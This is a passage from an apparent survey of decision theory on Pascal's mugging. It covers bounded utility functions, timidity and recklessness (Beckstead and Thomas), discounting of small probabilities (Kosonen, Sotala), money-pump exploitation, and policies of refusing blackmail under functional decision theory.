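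Someone who dislikes this can treat the bound as an attitude to risk. In expected utility theory, the function an agent maximises doesn't have to match how good or bad it thinks outcomes are. The agent can agree that 3^^^3 deaths are 3^^^3 times as bad as one and still use a bounded function when it gambles. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this makes the agent extremely risk seeking about losses, since it will accept a chance of something vastly worse for a slight chance of escaping. They also consider Lara Buchak's rival theory, which handles attitudes to risk by adjusting the probabilities. A probability p of an outcome with utility u counts for r(p) × u, where r(p) is the adjusted probability. Since r(p) is above zero whenever p is, a large enough u still outweighs a tiny probability, so this theory needs a bound as well.

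### Arguments for a bound

One argument for bounding utility comes from de Blanc's theorem that a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded. According to Ord, many decision theorists have also concluded from the St Petersburg game that unbounded utilities are irrational. Others keep unbounded utilities and look for ways to rank gambles without giving each a number. Ord uses his own infinite numbers to value the game at about log₂ ω, and a 50% chance of playing it at exactly half that. The convergence argument therefore shows that the standard calculation needs a bound, but someone willing to change the calculation may not need one.

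A second argument tries to show that an agent without a bound will accept certain loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* is a post in a series about utilitarian values, and *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes an infinite set of bets devised by the philosopher Vann McGee. The following version uses a fair coin, tossed until it lands heads:

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if heads first comes on toss 1 | 6 if it first comes on toss 2 |
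| 2 | 7 if it first comes on toss 2 | 22 if it first comes on toss 3 |
| 3 | 23 if it first comes on toss 3 | 62 if it first comes on toss 4 |

The first bet is worth −½ × 1 + ¼ × 6 = 1, and every later bet in the series is also worth 1, so the agent wants them all. But if heads first comes on toss 3, the agent wins 22 on the second bet and loses 23 on the third. Whenever heads comes, the agent ends up 1 unit worse off. The stakes must keep growing to guarantee this loss, and a bounded utility function prevents that growth.

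Nobody can place infinitely many bets. An agent that takes only the first three has a 7/8 chance of losing 1 unit and a 1/16 chance of winning 62, which is a favorable long shot. McGee replied that it would be surprising if rationality depended on facing only finitely many choices. A commenter under the post compared the puzzle to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which gives plus or minus infinity depending on how one groups the terms. Mathematicians accept that some series have no sum, rather than concluding that there is a largest integer. That is a fair reply for a mathematician, but an agent still has to act.

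The argument most relevant to this report's question is about learning. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility can choose between two separate St Petersburg games with prizes in units of utility, and the second game pays one unit more in every case. The second game is clearly better. But its result will be some finite number, such as 65, and the agent values the unplayed first game above any finite number. An agent who chose the second game can therefore be sure that learning its result, whatever it is, will make them wish they had chosen the first. If the games gave punishments instead of prizes, every possible result would be good news.

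Beckstead and Thomas build a similar game from recklessness alone, without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. The reckless agent must then give up one of two principles. One is that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case. The other is that an option is better than a gamble if it is better than each of the gamble's possible results.

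Hayden Wilkinson had used a similar idea about learning to argue for recklessness. He showed that someone who isn't reckless may prefer a risky option to a safe one while unsure how many people flourished in the ancient Indus Valley, even though they know that any answer archaeologists might find would end that preference. It seems irrational to keep a preference that one knows more information would remove. But *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) points out that the principle behind this complaint is inconsistent with recklessness, because of games like the two above. Russell's 2021 draft adds that such principles, together with other standard axioms, lead to maximising the expected value of a bounded utility function. An agent that does this never expects free information to make its choices worse.

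*Why I'm a fanatic*, a defence of recklessness posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that these cases show how strange infinity is, and that they trouble many views equally. This reply is less convincing because an agent can't avoid infinitely many possibilities by declining to gamble. An open-minded agent already has infinitely many hypotheses about what refusing a mugger will do.

People on LessWrong often make a simpler argument that anyone who would always refuse already has bounded utility. Suppose that someone wouldn't give up 1 unit of utility to avoid a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of any loss, however large. If they maximise expected utility, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ times any possible loss must be at most 1, so no loss can exceed 10¹⁰⁰ units. This is correct, but it applies only to people who would refuse at a fixed probability. Someone with a leverage penalty also refuses the mugger, but might pay if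 somebody could guarantee the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance. Decision theory doesn't require a bound either. A participant in *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?* notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem gives every agent with suitably consistent preferences a utility function, but leaves open whether it is bounded.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue against a bound with a story. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

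Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Anyone who evaluates risky options has to accept one of three things:

- Recklessness: taking all the trades is right.
- Timidity: at some point, a tiny loss of probability outweighs any increase in the reward, however large.
- Non-transitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, and yet the last isn't better than the first.

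An agent that maximises expected value is timid about gains exactly when its utility function has an upper bound, and timid about losses exactly when it has a lower bound.

A reversed version of the story, in which the devil trades in suffering, shows what a floor on utility involves. The victim starts with a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. The devil offers to divide the suffering by ten if the victim lets its probability rise by a tenth of a percent. Someone who accepts every such offer ends up with one year of suffering for certain. Like a mugger's victim who hands over five dollars, they accept a certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a vast one, but their loss is much larger.

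The agent with the curve above and B at 10⁶ avoids this by refusing the early trades. Dividing 10 billion units of suffering by ten lowers its loss by only 0.09%, from 999,900 to 999,001, but the probability rises by 0.1%. The agent therefore prefers to keep the risk of the greater suffering. It accepts trades only once the suffering is below about 9 billion units.

A lower bound on utility is hard to defend if one thinks about the people who would suffer. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of a bad life become less bad as they accumulate, and they think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about losses. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of misery is already very close to the bound. An agent facing a coin toss would then accept 10⁸⁰ years of misery on heads instead of 10¹⁰ to shorten an hour of misery on tails by one second.

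Timidity about gains has a similar problem even when the gain is modest and unlikely. In another of their examples, a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid agent might say that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives would be no better. Suppose the raffle changes so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but has a 1% chance of saving only 999. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the other to 998. After a thousand such changes, a win has a 99% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and a 1% chance of saving nobody. The overall chance of saving anyone is now 9.9%, so the agent must consider this raffle no better than the original. It must therefore object to at least one of the changes, even though each saves ten times as many people in the usual case and at most one fewer in the rare case.

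In *Against being fanatical*, Birnbaum (2025) nevertheless rejects recklessness, relying on a general account of how people build normative theories. But given the trilemma, neither side can refute the other just by showing that its view has an absurd consequence, because every view has one.

### Suffering in other galaxies

A bound on total suffering makes the importance of one more atrocity depend on how many there have been. With the curve above, a million units of harm lowers utility by 500,000 in a world with no other harm. If distant galaxies already contain 10¹² units of suffering, the same million lowers it by only one millionth of a unit.

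The cost of paying the mugger shrinks as well. In choices between small harms, the two reductions nearly cancel out, but they don't when the mugger threatens an enormous harm. Suppose paying also causes one unit of suffering, perhaps because the five dollars would have gone to charity. With 10¹² units in the background, that unit counts for about 10⁻¹², while 1 unit of loss still separates the agent from the floor. The threshold probability for paying has fallen from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. On this curve, an altruist who learns that the universe is full of suffering will therefore pay in response to less probable threats.

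Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has some dependence of this kind, if remote lives count. In their example, nothing we do affects whether n people will exist in another galaxy:

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| We do nothing | n people there | nobody | nobody |
| First project | n people there | n people here | nobody |
| Second project | n people there, N here | nobody | nobody |

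Let p be a trillion times q, and N a trillion times n. Considered by itself, the second project is far better, since it creates a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability. But if we look at the total population, the first project gives n people with probability p + q, and the second gives n + N people with the slightly lower probability p. Timidity implies that in some such case the second project is no better.

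Russell replies that reckless agents have the same trouble. Suppose lottery W creates 2, 4, 8 … happy people with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Lotteries X and Y also depend on a separate toss of a fair coin. X creates 1 person if the coin lands heads, and one fewer than twice the number W creates if it lands tails. Y does the same with heads and tails reversed. X and Y therefore each create 1, 3, 7 … people with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. These are W's outcomes with one fewer person in each, so W is better than either.

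If remote events don't matter, W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But however the extra coin lands, X and Y together create 1 + (2W − 1) = 2W people, as many as two copies of W. Anyone who cares only about the number of happy people must therefore let remote events affect some choices, deny that options with the same probabilities for the same results are equally good, or deny that an option certain to turn out better is better.

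Beckstead and Thomas can adopt a weaker principle, on which we ignore remote events only when the options have finitely many possible results. Russell agrees that this principle is consistent and would support their argument, but every reason he sees to believe it is also a reason to believe the general principle, which he has refuted. His point weakens the objection without removing it, because their example involves nothing infinite and still seems wrong.

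An agent with bounded values can also avoid the objection. Russell describes one that adds a bounded utility function for its own region to another for the rest of the universe. Remote suffering then makes no difference to local choices, and the total is still bounded. The drawback is that events in one region can't always make up for events in another, so where people live matters, not just how many there are.

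The agent could instead use a single utility curve that approaches its floor exponentially. Background suffering then shrinks the utility lost by paying and the remaining distance to the floor by the same factor, so the threshold stays the same. However, the background may also contain happiness. To ignore that too, the agent has to extend the same curve to gains, where it rises without limit. This curve is the mirror image of Russell's −2⁻ⁿ, and it leaves the agent safe from threats but still vulnerable to promises. Russell's 2021 draft proves more generally that, under several plausible principles, including indifference to a known background, an agent must be reckless about gains, losses, or both.

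### Where the bound comes from

The figure of 10⁶ in the running example was arbitrary and rather low. If the unit is five dollars, B is five million dollars. An agent that would give up that much to save one stranger's life couldn't regard the death of everyone on Earth as any worse than that stranger's death.

To count 8 billion deaths in full at the same rate, B must be at least 8 × 10¹⁵. A learner that puts half of its prior on "never" could still manage this, because about 90 million unpunished refusals would be enough. Counting 10⁸⁰ possible future lives in full as well would require a B of 10⁸⁶, and the learner would have to refuse about 10⁴³ muggers. A participant in *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?* objects that bounds are arbitrary and that the mugging still works if they are wide enough. The mugging stops working once the agent has enough evidence, but with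 a bound of 10⁸⁶ nobody could collect that much by counting refusals.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* bases the bound on introspection. When its author imagines a utopia and tries to improve it, the improvements seem to get smaller and smaller, whereas someone who cared only about paperclips could always picture a world with more of them. One commenter asks why each additional happy life or day of happiness should contribute less, other than to escape Pascal's mugging, and suspects that people overlook ways for utility to be unbounded, particularly in the negative direction. Another objects that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like a failure to care about large numbers, while an astronomically high one is no different in practice from having none. The author replies that the bound is very high, above their hopes for humanity even if superintelligent AI turns out well, but probably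 not wildly above them, and that the post isn't meant to be practical.

Introspection supports a lower bound on utility less well than an upper bound. A person can imagine a life with nothing left to improve, but it is harder to imagine so many people being tortured that one more hardly matters. The best support for a lower bound may be that it seems right to refuse the mugger whenever the probability is small enough. That is a legitimate reason to choose a utility function, but it doesn't determine the exact value of B.

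### Mugged within the bound

A mugger can also exploit the shape of the utility curve. A 2012 LessWrong post describes an agent that values a billion years of life at 80 units, a googol years (10¹⁰⁰) at 99, and 4^^^^4 years at just under 100. After the agent has enjoyed 4^^^^4 years, a stranger tells it that those years were an illusion and that it is really a billion years old and living in a simulation. He offers to extend its life to a googol years for five dollars.

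The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if he is telling the truth, paying is worth 19 units, and five dollars is worth almost nothing to an agent so close to its maximum. If the money is worth 10⁻³⁰ units, the agent should pay when it thinks the chance that he is honest is more than about 5 × 10⁻³². The stranger promises far less than the agent believes it already has, but he gets the money because everything else the agent could do with it is worth even less.

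Beckstead and Thomas give a moral version. In a just and happy society, historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that past generations lived in misery. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive, while another would help only a few people, and only if the theory were true. If the past was good, the world's value is already near its upper bound and helping everyone adds almost nothing, so a timid agent may choose the second policy.

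Threats work in the same way. An agent near the top of its range can still lose a lot of utility, but the cost of paying has become tiny, so c/B is tiny too. Discounting the future at a fixed rate avoids this. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, the whole future is always worth 100 times the present year, and an agent with the same income every year has the same threshold at any age. But a year of suffering that begins in a thousand years then counts only about 1/23,000 as much as one that begins today.

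These cases aren't very worrying for an ordinary victim, because most people have no reason to think their lives are close to as good as they could be. They matter more for an agent that counts everyone's welfare, since it may have no idea how close the universe is to either limit.

### Unsure about one's own values

An agent may also be unsure whether its values are bounded. For example, it might think that additional suffering probably matters less and less, but give some weight to a theory on which every additional victim matters as much as the first. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this uncertainty is enough to make the agent reckless.

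They assume that every theory the agent takes seriously ranks options by expected utility, and that the agent does so too. They also assume that it goes along with its theories when they agree. If all of them say that one option is at least as good as another, and one says it is better, the agent prefers it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions,

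u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

in which every weight α is positive. If harm has no lower limit on one of these theories, the sum has no lower limit either, except in unusual cases where two theories pull in opposite directions.

Suppose the unbounded theory gets a weight of one in a million, and a billion unpunished refusals have brought Δ down to 10⁻¹⁸. A threat of N units then counts for at least 10⁻¹⁸ × 10⁻⁶ × N on the unbounded theory alone. Any threat above 10²⁴ units outweighs the 1 unit lost by paying, and the mugger can again make a threat that large.

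Uncertainty about where the bound lies can have the same effect. If the agent gives a weight of ½ to a bound of 10⁶, ¼ to 10⁷, ⅛ to 10⁸ and so on, every theory it considers is bounded, but the weighted average of the bounds is infinite. To keep the average finite, the agent must choose weights in advance that shrink faster than the bounds grow, much as it would with a leverage penalty.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, finds the same problem in a popular rule for moral uncertainty. The rule treats doubts about values like doubts about facts, so it is reckless in the same way as expected value theory. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, extends the worry to people who are unsure how to treat risk, including whether to ignore very small probabilities, and argues that even someone who thinks recklessness is unlikely to be correct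 should usually act on it.

Beckstead and Thomas leave open whether to accept this conclusion or to reject the way of handling uncertainty that leads to it. One alternative, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman call "My Favourite Theory", is to act on whichever theory one finds most probable. An agent that thinks a bounded theory is most likely could then refuse the mugger, but it would have to ignore every other theory, however much is at stake. Another alternative is to deny, as Brian Weatherson does, that there are interesting rules about how uncertainty over values should affect one's choices.

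These replies reject a rule about how to act, and experience may not help an agent that keeps the rule. Watching muggers fail to carry out their threats lowers the probability of punishment, but it isn't evidence about whether the three-trillionth victim would matter as much as the first.

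## Ignoring small probabilities

An agent that can't decide whether its values are bounded could keep its values and change how it calculates expected utility. Under small-probability discounting, it treats every probability below some threshold as zero. Once the chance of punishment counts as zero, the mugger gains nothing by raising N.

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring small probabilities in 1714, as an answer to the St Petersburg game. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) quotes his advice that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". With a threshold of 10⁻¹², only the first 39 possible prizes in that game still count, so someone who values every dollar equally should pay about $39 to play. The rule can also give a defined value to the sums that de Blanc proved undefined, because at most a trillion separate outcomes can each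 have a probability of 10⁻¹² or more. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational agent may ignore small probabilities, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that it should.

Suppose agents in the running example ignore probabilities below the threshold of 10⁻¹². After a billion unpunished refusals, an agent that initially considered all rates of punishment equally likely puts the chance of punishment at 10⁻⁹. This is above the threshold, so a large enough threat makes it pay. An agent that started with a 50% probability that refusals are never punished puts the chance at 10⁻¹⁸, which is below the threshold, so it refuses whether the mugger threatens 10²⁰ units or 3^^^^3.

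If the mugger demands 1 unit, ignoring probabilities below 10⁻¹² protects an agent at the same probabilities as bounding its losses at 10¹² units. Above that threshold, the two defences differ. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, an agent with bounded losses will pay at most 1,000 units, but an agent that only ignores small probabilities, and has unbounded utility, will pay any finite price if the threat is large enough.

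### Which threshold?

Kosonen reports three proposals:

| | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, which reasonable people ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a man of 47 is to die within a day than a man of 37 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row |

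The eighteenth-century thresholds of Buffon and Condorcet seem too high. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure themselves against one-in-a-million risks or act to prevent them. Monton thinks each person may choose a threshold, within reason. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a 2025 LessWrong question, objects that people have argued at length about how to respond to muggers but said comparatively little about where a principled threshold would lie. One option it considers is to have no threshold and accept whatever expected utility recommends. Its author suspects that some limit will be necessary in practice even if recklessness is correct in theory.

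With any exact threshold, the agent treats some nearly identical risks very differently. If the threshold is 10⁻¹², the agent would give up a fortune to avoid a large enough loss with a probability of 1.01 × 10⁻¹², but nothing to avoid the same loss at 0.99 × 10⁻¹². Someone who finds the sacrifice absurd at the lower probability will hardly find it sensible at the higher one. A vague threshold makes the jump less abrupt, but the agent still makes reckless choices above it.

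### One event or ten?

The agent also has to decide what counts as a single possibility. Suppose it assigns a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² to the mugger punishing it for refusing. He has ten identical dungeons, and the agent has no idea which one he would use. The probability of punishment is above the threshold, but the probability of imprisonment in any particular dungeon is 5 × 10⁻¹³, which is below it. An agent that lists the dungeons separately ignores all ten and refuses.

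Dividing a risk over time or among people has the same effect. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* notes that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. Each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so the shot looks good for each of them, although the bullet will probably hit someone.

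Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is ten trillion, each result has a probability of about 10⁻¹³. Someone who ignores probabilities this small and considers the results one at a time will ignore all of them, even though the average prize is about five trillion dollars. They could instead ignore results only until the total probability ignored reaches a threshold, but Pruss objects that this rule doesn't specify which results to ignore first.

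One remedy is to count outcomes as the same if the agent doesn't care which of them happens. The ten identical dungeons then count as one outcome, but the remedy doesn't help with Pruss's lottery, or with dungeons that differ slightly in temperature. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging each outcome with its neighbours until the group is probable enough to count. Someone then has to decide how far a neighbourhood extends, and a wide enough one would contain both a beating and 3^^^^3 deaths. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no version of the approach can avoid depending on how the agent divides up the possibilities.

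This is especially troubling for an agent that learns. An agent that at first thinks only of "punishment" might discover that the mugger has ten different dungeons. It could then leave the danger out of its calculation, even though the danger hasn't changed.

### Kosonen's versions of the rule

Kosonen looks for a version without these faults. The simplest one ignores improbable outcomes and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. An agent that does this sees no difference between nothing and a free ticket with a tiny chance of a million dollars. It could consult the ignored outcomes to break ties, but that isn't enough. Let the threshold be 3%, and compare two gambles:

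| | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Second gamble | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The second gamble never pays less than the first and sometimes pays more. But the agent ignores the chance of winning $100 in both, because it is 1% in the first and 2% in the second. The first gamble then has a 50/99 chance of $10, worth about $5.05, and the second has a 49/98 chance, worth $5, so the agent chooses the first.

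It could ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and otherwise nothing. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on a 1 and otherwise $1. If the agent compares two options at a time and separates only the states that make a difference to those two, its preferences go round in a circle:

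- It prefers A to B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count.
- It prefers B to C, because it ignores the 1% chance of $1,000.
- It prefers C to A. The numbers 1 and 2 are now separate states with a probability of 1% each, so it ignores both, and on every other number C pays $1 and A pays nothing.

Kosonen finds tail discounting more plausible. The agent arranges an option's outcomes from worst to best, then removes probability equal to the threshold from each end. In the dungeon example, the agent discards the worst 10⁻¹² and keeps the other 4 × 10⁻¹², however many dungeons it distinguishes. Tail discounting also ranks the two gambles in the table correctly if the agent breaks ties by ordinary expected utility.

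However, it protects the agent only if the threatened outcome is otherwise improbable. Suppose the agent already faces a 1% chance of something equally terrible, whatever it does. Cutting off the worst 10⁻¹² then removes only a tiny part of that 1%. If refusing adds another 10⁻¹⁸ to the chance, the addition stays in the calculation, and a large enough N makes the agent pay. Kosonen describes alternatives that depend only on how much an option changes things compared with doing nothing, so an agent using one of them would ignore the extra 10⁻¹⁸. But she notes that such a rule can lead an agent to reject one option for another even when the rejected option has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

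*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel 2023) argues that this difficulty is general. A discounter needs a procedure for separating the small probabilities that cause trouble from the harmless ones. According to Cibinel, any precise procedure either gives verdicts as reckless as those discounting was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences.

### Paying to lose a choice

Kosonen's most serious objection is that someone can exploit an agent that ignores small probabilities with a short sequence of trades. Suppose the agent's threshold is 2%. It holds a gamble with a 98% chance of paying $1 and a 2% chance of leading to a coin toss, which either wins $1 or loses $1,000,000. If the agent reaches the toss, someone will offer to let it skip the toss and get $0.

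The agent knows that it would accept the offer to walk away, since a 50% chance of losing a million dollars is far too large to ignore. At the start, though, the chance of that loss is only 1%, so the agent ignores it and sees accepting the offer only as giving up a 1% chance of a dollar. It will therefore pay half a cent to cancel the offer. It could have kept the same gamble for free by turning the offer down later, and accepting the offer would have saved it $10,000 on average.

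The reasoner could avoid the fee by resolving at the start to turn down the offer. But if the toss comes up, it must risk a million dollars for the sake of one dollar when it could walk away. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory recommends this, and the possible loss could be as large as we like.

Another policy is to choose whatever looks best at each step, ignoring later steps. This agent keeps its half cent but falls for other schemes. With a threshold just below 1%, it accepts a 1% chance of $10 at the risk of losing a cent. If it wins, it exchanges the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $10. If it wins again, it exchanges the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million and a 99% chance of losing $10,000. Overall, it has a one in a million chance of the largest prize, far below its threshold, and is almost certain to lose money.

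A defender of discounting could say that the agent never had the option of keeping its gamble for free, because it knew it would walk away from the toss. Kosonen answers that the option was unavailable because of the agent's own preferences, which the example is meant to criticise. She acknowledges that agents with unbounded utility who don't discount can also be exploited, but the schemes that exploit them involve infinitely many possibilities, whereas a discounter loses money after a single trade.

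The scheme works because new evidence can move a probability across the threshold, so agents that learn are especially vulnerable to it. Suppose the agent gives the mugger's story a probability of 10⁻¹³, which is below its threshold, and ignores it. It gives a probability of 10⁻¹¹, which is above the threshold, to seeing the sky open. If it saw that, it would consider the story 1% likely and hand over its whole fortune of 10¹² units. Because the agent currently ignores the threat, it regards handing over the fortune as a waste, with an expected loss of 10 units. It would therefore pay up to 10 units for a blindfold to avoid seeing the evidence. An agent that maximises the expected value of a bounded utility function never pays to avoid evidence in this way.

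### What a lifetime can be expected to bring

Sotala (2015), in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, tries to justify the threshold with a common defence of expected utility, that someone who takes many bets will probably end up with something close to their average value. Suppose a mugger offers 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, with a 10⁻²¹ chance of delivering them. A person who accepted such a deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals. The chance that none paid off would be 0.999999999998, so the person would almost certainly never get anything close to the average value.

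Sotala therefore proposes ignoring a probability if someone who took such deals all their life would expect fewer than one to pay off. Someone with a short time to live should then ignore higher probabilities than someone with a long time to live, which Sotala finds intuitive. But a limit of one is probably too high, because it would mean not wearing seat belts. Sotala would let people choose a lower limit according to their attitude to risk, but sees no objective way to set it. One commenter replied that choosing a lower number just defines the problem away.

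The running example shows how large a risk the agent can ignore under the original limit. Suppose the agent has refused a billion muggers and expects to meet another billion. Under Laplace's rule, the expected number of future punishments is slightly below one, so the limit implies that the agent should ignore them. Yet the agent thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of those muggers will punish it.

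The commenter also imagined an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Each risk alone is negligible, but the chance of getting at least one disease is about 63%. Another reader suggested adding up all the dangers of a given probability before applying the limit. That helps with the diseases, but the agent still has to decide which dangers belong together.

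Kosonen's dialogue *Pascal's Hell* supports part of Sotala's argument. Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will create an astronomical number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer for fifty years and then receive the same offer again. The chance of even one heads in a billion years, or 20 million tosses, is less than one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts every time, because the number of planets is large enough to make up for the odds. Nobody in the story is mistaken about the coin or has anything left to learn about it, and always refusing is almost certain to turn out better. This defeats the long-run defence of expected utility in such cases. Other defences rest on axioms of consistent preference, including the one that a discounter violates in the coin-toss scheme.

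Maximising the median outcome is closely related to tail discounting. The median has half of the probability on either side, so tail discounting with a threshold of almost 50% ignores nearly everything except the median. An agent that maximises the median refuses a single mugger whenever the chance of punishment is below one half.

A commenter under Sotala's post suggested choosing the threshold that gives the best median result over a whole life. Suppose muggers punish refusals at a known rate p, and the agent will meet L of them. An agent that always refuses will then more likely than not be punished at least once if p is above about 0.69/L, which is roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a billion muggers. The number of encounters therefore sets the threshold, and nobody has to pick it. But the agent ignores how bad the worse half of its possible lives is, so it would accept a 49% chance of lifelong torture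 to save a few dollars.

### Could experience supply the threshold?

An agent's own fallibility might give a less arbitrary threshold. Another commenter on the post reasoned that at least one of the roughly ten billion people alive must be having experiences completely disconnected from reality. Nobody can be sure of not being that person, so the commenter saw little reason to worry about any probability below one in ten billion. Someone replied that we set aside the possibility of undetectable madness because a mad person can't tell which choices would be good. That reason would apply even if madness were common, so it doesn't support a threshold.

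A careful learner could measure how often its models fail. Suppose that it has made 100,000 predictions it considered practically certain, and one was wrong. Its model of muggers gives punishment a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but there is a chance of about 10⁻⁵ that the model is wrong. If punishment would then have a probability of one in a million, the overall probability is

10⁻¹⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻¹¹.

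Allowing for error makes the threat ten million times more probable, which brings it above the threshold of 10⁻¹². Because a high failure rate is a good reason to doubt that a probability is as low as 10⁻¹⁸, it is a poor reason to treat that probability as zero.

The possibility of error might still make the agent doubt that refusing is more dangerous than paying. That doubt would justify ignoring the difference in danger only if the agent's errors were equally likely to go either way, and with enormous stakes they would have to balance almost perfectly. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend advises him to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities when he plans for future muggings. That is sensible, but Pascal must then estimate the size and direction of those mistakes and use the estimates in another expected-utility calculation.

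Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail* proposes that artificial agents ignore probabilities below a threshold, based on "cognitive skepticism". If doubt about one's own reasoning justifies the threshold, it should fall as the reasoning improves, and a perfect reasoner shouldn't ignore any probability, however small. Suppose such a reasoner knows that a machine has exactly a 10⁻¹³ chance of punishing a refusal with a loss of 10²⁰ units. It can't attribute the expected loss of ten million units to a faulty model. It could point out, as Sotala does, that it will almost certainly never encounter such a punishment, or say that it doesn't care about risks this small. Both responses express attitudes to risk, and the reasoner's evidence about the machine neither supports nor undermines them.

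Most people would say, more simply, that they know the mugger is lying. Kosonen discusses a rule that tells agents to ignore whatever they know to be false, and finds that it leads to the same kind of exploitation. Suppose someone has a lottery ticket that wins a modest prize if at least five of its seven numbers come up. Another ticket wins a fortune, but only if all seven do. The person knows that the second ticket will lose, but not that the first will. If five numbers came up, they would no longer know that the other two were wrong, and would gladly exchange the first ticket for the second. At present they see that exchange as giving up a prize for nothing, so they will pay to make it impossible.

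### Hell below the threshold

Under this rule, the agent treats the chance of hell as zero when it makes a decision, so hell's infinite badness has no effect and the agent doesn't need to bound its utility. No amount of evidence could achieve this by itself. The agent also doesn't have to believe that hell is impossible. It keeps its probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and continues to update it, so strong enough evidence could raise it above the threshold and make it count again. The 2025 LessWrong question lists the blunter option of ignoring infinite stakes altogether, but that would leave the agent exposed to a threat against 3^^^^3 people.

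Tail discounting gives less protection, because many people think, for reasons unrelated to muggers, that their chance of going to hell is more than one in a trillion. Tail discounting then leaves hell in the calculation, and any difference that paying makes to the chance of hell can again determine whether to pay. Kosonen similarly notes that an agent with a real hope of going to heaven would rarely discount anything.

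An agent that follows the rule may also never collect the evidence it needs. If it gave "never" a prior probability of 1/2 but has always paid, it still assigns punishment a probability of 1/4, far above the threshold, so it keeps paying any finite amount to avoid hell. If hell begins only after death, watching other people refuse to pay can't lower that probability either. In that case, the agent can ignore hell only if its prior probability of hell was already below the threshold.

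## Refusing threats as a policy

Unlike a radioactive atom, a mugger wants something. If he threatens people to make money, an agent known to pay will receive more threats than one known to refuse, because muggers have no reason to threaten an agent who won't pay. Many people therefore think the agent should commit in advance to refusing every threat. This defence doesn't require a special prior or a bound on utility.

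### Blackmailers who can predict

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an example in which refusing clearly leaves the victim better off. A blackmailer has a secret whose release would cost her and her victim $1 million each. She can start a program that will publish the secret unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop it herself once it is running. She predicts people perfectly, and starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim now receives a blackmail letter from her.

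Under causal decision theory, which compares what each action would bring about from now on, the victim should pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that the agent instead ask what would happen if its whole way of deciding produced one answer or the other. The blackmailer's prediction depends on that answer too. If the answer is "pay", the letter comes and the victim loses $1,000, but if it is "refuse", the letter never comes. The victim should therefore refuse, even after receiving the letter.

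In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a closely related method, policy selection. The agent works out the best rule for responding to anything it might observe and then follows that rule, instead of looking for the best action after each observation.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, argues against their theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One worry is that a victim who already has the letter can't prevent its arrival, so refusing only costs an extra $999,000. The dispute matters less to someone who can plan ahead, because causal decision theory also recommends a binding promise to refuse if the victim makes it before the blackmailer makes her prediction.

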